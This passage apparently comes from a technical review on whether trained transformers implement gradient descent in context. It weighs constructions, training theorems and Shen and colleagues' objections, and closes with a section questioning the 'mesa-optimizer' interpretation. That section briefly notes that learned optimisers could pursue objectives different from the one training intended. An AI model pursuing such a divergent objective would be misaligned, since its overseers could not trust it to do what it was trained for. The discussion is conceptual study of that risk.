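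The optimal algorithm depends more on the distribution of the inputs than on that of the labels. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the true weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the best layer preconditions its step with $\Sigma^{-1}$. But Mahankali and colleagues also show that, for standard Gaussian inputs, one gradient descent step on the *linear* regression loss stays optimal for many nonlinear targets. The theorem requires only that rotating the inputs or reversing the sign of the target function leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. Random neural networks of any depth meet this condition if their first and last layers have independent Gaussian weights.

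The optimal gradient descent step can be useless. Suppose the label is $(w^\top x)^2$ in half of the prompts and $-(w^\top x)^2$ in the other half. The conditions of the theorem hold, but no linear model helps predict these labels, so the best learning rate is zero and the layer outputs zero for every query. The layer uses linear regression here because of what its architecture can compute, even though the task is not linear.

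Mahankali and colleagues defend the study of such small networks by arguing that a language model, though large, has to perform many tasks and so may have only limited capacity for each. This is plausible, but they don't measure this capacity.

### The course of training

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that training can reach this minimum. They analyse gradient flow on the average loss over infinitely many noise-free prompts. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the layer converges to a global minimum, where its key-query product contains a multiple of the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues had found optimal.

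The loss is not convex, so training can stall from some starting weights. With one input dimension, for example, the prediction depends on the product of two trained numbers. If both start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so training never begins. The theorem assumes starting weights that avoid such points. The block of $P W_V$ that handles labels starts at a positive number $s$, the input block of $W_K^\top W_Q$ starts at $s$ times a suitable positive semidefinite matrix, and all other blocks start at zero. For 20 pairs and five uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, $s$ has to be below 0.83. With these starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the remaining excess loss, so training can't stall.

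The theorem's main limitation is its special initialization. The blocks of weights that start at zero stay there throughout training, so the theorem doesn't show that training would drive them to zero from an ordinary random initialization. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave other initializations to future work.

Their formula also predicts how the trained layer will fail. With the five inputs above, a layer trained on 20 pairs predicts only 77% of the correct value on average, even if the test prompt is infinitely long, because its weights still contain the correction for short prompts. Doubling all the context inputs makes $S$ four times as large, and so also quadruples the layer's prediction for a given query, while the least squares prediction stays the same. Garg and colleagues had seen their much larger transformers fail under such scaling too. A network can therefore behave like least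 squares on the kind of prompts it was trained for while running a different algorithm.

Training on prompts with varying covariances doesn't fix the single layer's errors. If the variance of each coordinate is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average prediction for very long prompts is a third of the correct value. GPT-2 models with 20 input dimensions did better after such training, but they were still less accurate than least squares when the test variances were nine times larger. Their errors also jumped when test prompts were longer than training prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect that the positional encodings cause this jump, since training never updates the encodings for positions beyond the training length.

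Real training also uses a finite number of prompts. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study this case for a linear attention layer whose value matrix is fixed. The prediction is then linear in the trained weights, so training is a least-squares problem, and they can solve for its entire course. With 20 input dimensions, 420 trained weights affect the prediction. If there are only 300 training prompts, the loss is flat along at least 120 directions in weight space. Without weight decay, training doesn't change the weights along these directions, so the layer can fit every training prompt without learning to perform the gradient step. The theorems that assume infinitely many prompts rule out this kind of memorisation by that assumption.

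### Comparing trained weights with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from small random weights, with every weight free to change. They compared the trained layer with their construction, set to the learning rate that gave the lowest loss.

In the first comparison, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss, almost identical predictions and almost identical sensitivity to changes in the query. The trained matrices, rescaled as described earlier, also matched the construction.

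Next they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. Two networks can have the same loss but be unrelated solutions, and a network halfway between them then usually performs badly. Here the halfway network had the same loss as both originals. This test requires the rescaling. If one trained product were ten times its constructed counterpart and the other were one tenth of its counterpart, the trained layer would compute the same function as the constructed one. But averaging without rescaling would give factors of 5.5 and 0.55, making the halfway layer's predictions about three times too large.

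The last test used inputs from a different range than in training. All three networks, including the halfway one, again had the same loss. Agreement outside the training range is better evidence than agreement within it, because training does not push two different algorithms toward the same errors on prompts it never used.

For a single linear layer, these results agree with the theorems and fill the gap left by the special starting weights. The results are not fully independent of each other, because a linear attention layer has so few degrees of freedom that if its weights match, its predictions must match on every prompt. In deeper networks the tests can disagree, as they did for the five-layer network that resembled GD++, and the evidence for an algorithm comes mostly from the network's outputs.

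### One set of outputs, several algorithms

A trained network's outputs are a poor guide to which algorithm it runs when several algorithms produce similar outputs. For instance, the errors of the 12-layer network in the section on Newton's method closely resembled those of both Newton's iteration and gradient descent.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*. They analyse one softmax attention layer on linear regression where every input is one of $K$ orthogonal unit vectors. After training, the layer solves the task by lookup. It puts nearly all its attention on context tokens with the same input as the query and returns their label. If every vector appears equally often in the prompt, a gradient step from zero with $\eta = K$ gives the same answers.

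The two algorithms can be told apart only on prompts that include inputs from outside the training set. For example, suppose $K = 2$, the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are (2, 1). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives $u_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ and $u_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt 2$, with labels of 2.12 and 0.71. For the query $u_1$, the gradient step still returns 2.12. Under the formula that Deng and colleagues derive for the trained layer, both context tokens score zero, so the layer weights them equally and returns the average label, 1.41.

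The solution a network learns depends on both its architecture and the data. Exact matches never occur with Gaussian inputs, and a linear layer couldn't concentrate its attention this way anyway.

### Two hypotheses about language models

The theorems and experiments so far concern networks that saw nothing except regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such networks are a poor model of language models, which learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. They distinguish two hypotheses:

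- **Hypothesis 1.** For any transformer weights that result from pretraining, and for any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model or a part of it.
- **Hypothesis 2.** For a given task, there are some transformer weights for which this equivalence holds.

Constructions prove instances of Hypothesis 2, and Shen and colleagues accept those proofs. They object, fairly, that people use the terms "transformer" and "in-context learning" in discussing both hypotheses, which makes evidence for Hypothesis 2 look like evidence for Hypothesis 1.

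However, Hypothesis 1 is so strong that a single pretrained model handling a single task differently would refute it, and Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong. Even if it were refuted, some language models might still take gradient steps on some prompts. This weaker claim is more interesting, and Shen and colleagues' specific objections matter mainly for what they imply about it.

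### Zeros in the weight matrices

One objection is that the matrices in Proposition 1 contain far more zeros than those of a trained language model. Shen and colleagues compared them with LLaMa-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which represents each token by 4,096 numbers. They assume that the input and the label each have this length, so the key and query matrices each have $8192^2$ entries, about 67 million, of which only 4,096 are nonzero. Over 99.99% of the entries in these two matrices would therefore have to be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. In LLaMa's matrices, they found that far smaller shares of the entries were even close to zero.

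This rules out the literal matrices of Proposition 1, but not the computation, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Let $R$ be a rotation, and suppose the network stores $R e_i$ instead of $e_i$. If we replace the value matrix by $W_V R^\top$ and the output projection by $R P$, and the key and query matrices by $R W_K R^\top$ and $R W_Q R^\top$, all the attention scores stay the same, and each new token is the old one rotated by $R$. For a token with one input and one label, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the key matrix

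$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} ½ & ½ \\ ½ & ½ \end{pmatrix}.$$

Three of the four entries were zero and now none is, but the layer still takes the same gradient step. Nothing in a language model's training favours coordinates that keep inputs and labels in separate entries.

The assumed size of the regression is also questionable. A token with 4,096 numbers can't hold both an input and a label of 4,096 numbers each. If a language model runs regressions internally, their data presumably has fewer dimensions and shares the token with other information.

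Rotating the coordinates does not change a matrix's rank, so a test could use rank instead. In Proposition 1, the key matrix has rank $d$, and the rank of the value matrix equals the dimension of the label. Low rank alone would be weak evidence, since practical attention heads have low rank by design. It would be more convincing to find one part of the token that determines the attention scores and another that holds residuals, and to show that the residuals shrink from layer to layer.

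Shen and colleagues' weakest objection is that the factor $\eta/N$ in the output projection becomes infinite for a prompt without examples. A trained layer contains a fixed number in place of $\eta/N$, and without examples the attention sum is empty, so the update is zero whatever that number is. The fixed number does cause problems when prompts vary in length, as earlier sections described, but layers that average over the context avoid them.

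### Weights that keep changing

Shen and colleagues tracked the weights and in-context learning ability of GPT-J, a language model with public training checkpoints. Across the checkpoints they examined, the model's accuracy at classifying news articles from examples hardly changed, while its key, query and value matrices kept changing. They conclude that a whole family of weights can produce in-context learning, and that a proof for one particular choice of weights therefore can't explain it.

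The conclusion is right, but a construction already describes a family of equivalent weight settings. The layer's output depends only on the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and the rotation above gives more such settings. Training could move the weights a long way within this family. It could also change other parts of the network and leave the relevant heads almost untouched, and an average over all layers can't distinguish the two cases. Before using GPT-J as evidence for or against gradient descent, one would have to locate the heads responsible for in-context learning.

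### The order of the examples

A stronger objection is that in-context learning in language models depends on the order of the examples, while full-batch gradient descent doesn't, because it averages over all of them. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from the news classification task in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They varied much more than with gradient descent fine-tuning.

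This settles the question of exact equivalence to full-batch gradient descent, whether on the model itself or on an internal model, but leaves approximate equivalence open. A network could take an order-independent step in some layers while other layers give recent examples extra weight.

Sensitivity to the order of the examples also does not exclude every sequential method. Akyürek and colleagues' chain of operations processes the examples one at a time, as does the delta rule. Stacked layers with a causal mask converge to a result that depends on the order, even though each layer has the weights for a batch step. Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply by comparing LLaMa with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, a widely used variant that adapts its step sizes. They found in-context learning more sensitive to order than either.

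But a sequential method's sensitivity to the order of examples depends on its step size. For example, a linear model can start with zero weights and, after each example, add $\beta$ times the residual times the input to them. If the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, its prediction for the query (0, 1) is $3\beta - 2\beta^2$ in the given order and $3\beta$ in the reverse order. For $\beta = 0.1$ these are 0.28 and 0.30, so the order hardly matters. For $\beta = 1$ they are 1 and 3. Fine-tuning a large model requires small steps, while an internal linear model could take steps large enough to fit each new example completely. Low sensitivity to order in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about an internal descent, whose step size nobody knows.

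The drawback of this reply is that if any amount of order sensitivity fits some sequential variant, measuring order sensitivity no longer tests the general idea of gradient descent. Someone who proposes a particular variant has to predict how much the output changes when two examples swap places. The causal constructions yield such predictions for regression prompts, and researchers could check them in a language model.

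### Fine-tuning as a comparison

Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMa-7B one to eight examples from four classification tasks, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes of fine-tuning. They then compared the outputs directly, using accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The outputs from two prompts with the same examples in different orders matched each other much more closely than either matched the outputs of a fine-tuned model.

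In-context learning was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512 examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the prompt and then use what it already knows. Dherin and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that replacing the labels in the prompt with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance. A regression on those examples would have fitted the random labels, so gradient descent can be at most part of the explanation on such tasks.

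This is good evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the whole model. Deutch and colleagues call this idea the "strong" correspondence, to distinguish it from gradient descent on a small internal model. Their untrained baselines had already weakened the case for the strong correspondence.

To test the internal version, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, because Proposition 1 places the internal model there. The outputs still differed from those of in-context learning. However, even a network with exactly the weights of Proposition 1 would fail this test. Fine-tuning presents each example without a context, so the attention sum in that network is empty, the value matrix has no effect on the output, and its gradient is zero. Fine-tuning would therefore change nothing, but the same examples in a prompt would change the prediction.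 The construction also performs gradient descent on a squared error on internal vectors, whereas fine-tuning uses the language-modelling loss. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search through all possible internal models.

They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. Their experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they note that changes in architecture could lead to different results. In 2025, Dherin and colleagues still called implicit gradient descent a "prominent hypothesis".

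### How much existence is worth

Transformers can run many algorithms. Earlier sections gave weights for gradient descent, Newton's method, the Lasso, temporal-difference learning and a general-purpose computer. A trained network can't be running all of these on the same prompt, so a proof that it could run one of them is weak evidence that it does. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The existence proof would succeed whether or not the trained network runs the algorithm, because transformers can express almost anything.

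Some constructions are more informative about trained networks than others. Proposition 1 is exact, holds for any data, and needs only one layer with one attention head, so it fits in a small network. Small errors in the weights cause only small errors in the gradient descent step. The softmax construction by Hu and colleagues is at the other extreme, with many heads that look up numbers in a table.

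Even so, simplicity by itself doesn't make an algorithm likely. The results for one linear layer are firm because the layer can form only certain sums of products, and the prediction from one gradient step has the lowest loss among those it can make from these sums. More realistic networks, with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and more layers, have more alternatives. This makes the same kind of argument much harder, so the theorems about deeper stacks are weaker and it is less certain which algorithm training selects.

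Constructions are more reliable as upper bounds on how large a network a task needs. If one layer can take a gradient descent step, then a one-layer network that fails to do so has a training problem, not a lack of capacity. The linear copying layer that von Oswald and colleagues could not train is an example. But a construction with 1,600 layers doesn't show that the task needs that many, and trained networks with far fewer layers than an algorithm's construction have often matched or beaten that algorithm.

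Constructions also give testable predictions. A network whose weights implement one gradient descent step from zero has a particular pattern of blocks in $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Doubling the context inputs of a linear task multiplies the network's prediction by four. Doubling only the labels doubles the prediction, and this holds for any number of steps from zero on the squared error. In the running example, labels of 2 and 3 gave a prediction of 1.5, so labels of 4 and 6 must give 3. The networks of Vladymyrov and colleagues that estimate the noise from the labels can break this rule, which shows that they do more than gradient descent or GD++. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty follows the rule, so a network that passes this test isn't necessarily performing gradient descent. Making a convincing case for gradient descent requires several such tests, preferably including at least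 one that examines the network's internals.

### The "mesa-optimizer" reading

Von Oswald and colleagues conclude more broadly from their experiments that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, meaning that they learn models by gradient descent in the forward pass. They qualify this claim by noting that their understanding of the mechanism holds "at least in the domain of regression problems", that the trained networks sometimes match only the predictions and not the weights, and that deeper ones do better than plain gradient descent.

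However, the word already had an established meaning. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is an optimiser of this kind that arose through training. Mesa-optimizers matter in AI safety because their objectives could differ from the one that training was meant to instil.

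A stack of gradient-descent layers meets part of this definition. The linear models $W$ form a search space, and with a suitable step size each layer moves to a model with a lower in-context loss. But the network applies an update rule that equals the loss's gradient, without computing the loss or using it to compare candidates. For a single layer, the same formula is also a weighted average of labels, which few people would call a search.

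The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* welcomes the work as an example of mesa-optimisation and quotes an objection by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist argues that "optimiser" means nothing if the term also covers systems that can't adapt to a new objective, because for any program one can invent a function that its behaviour maximises. On this view, the networks implement "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed procedure, not as a general method that they could also apply to other objectives.

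The trained weights determine the objective and the prompt supplies the data, as the weights of Proposition 1 illustrate. If the layer were to minimise the average absolute error instead, the gradient would depend only on the signs of the residuals. In the running example, one step from zero with $\eta = 1$ would then give the weights (1, 0.5) and a prediction of 0.5, where squared error gave 1.5. No change to the examples can make the layer follow this rule on all prompts, because its values are linear in the labels and taking a sign is not a linear operation. A small change to the weights of Proposition 1 produces temporal-difference learning, which doesn't descend any fixed loss.

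Larger constructions are a little more flexible. The transformer by Bai and colleagues checks whether the labels are all 0 or 1, then runs logistic regression if they are and least squares if they aren't. The prompt therefore determines which loss is minimised, but only from the two options its designers built in.

The objection is stronger for language models, because nobody has shown what the objective would be. In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine asks which internal models GPT trains, on which loss functions, how it represents them in its activations, and how it determines the loss from a natural-language prompt. Most of these questions have answers for von Oswald and colleagues' regression networks: the internal model is linear, the loss is the squared error, the residuals are in the label slots, and the loss is the same for every prompt. Anyone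 claiming mesa-optimisation in a pretrained model would need equally specific answers.
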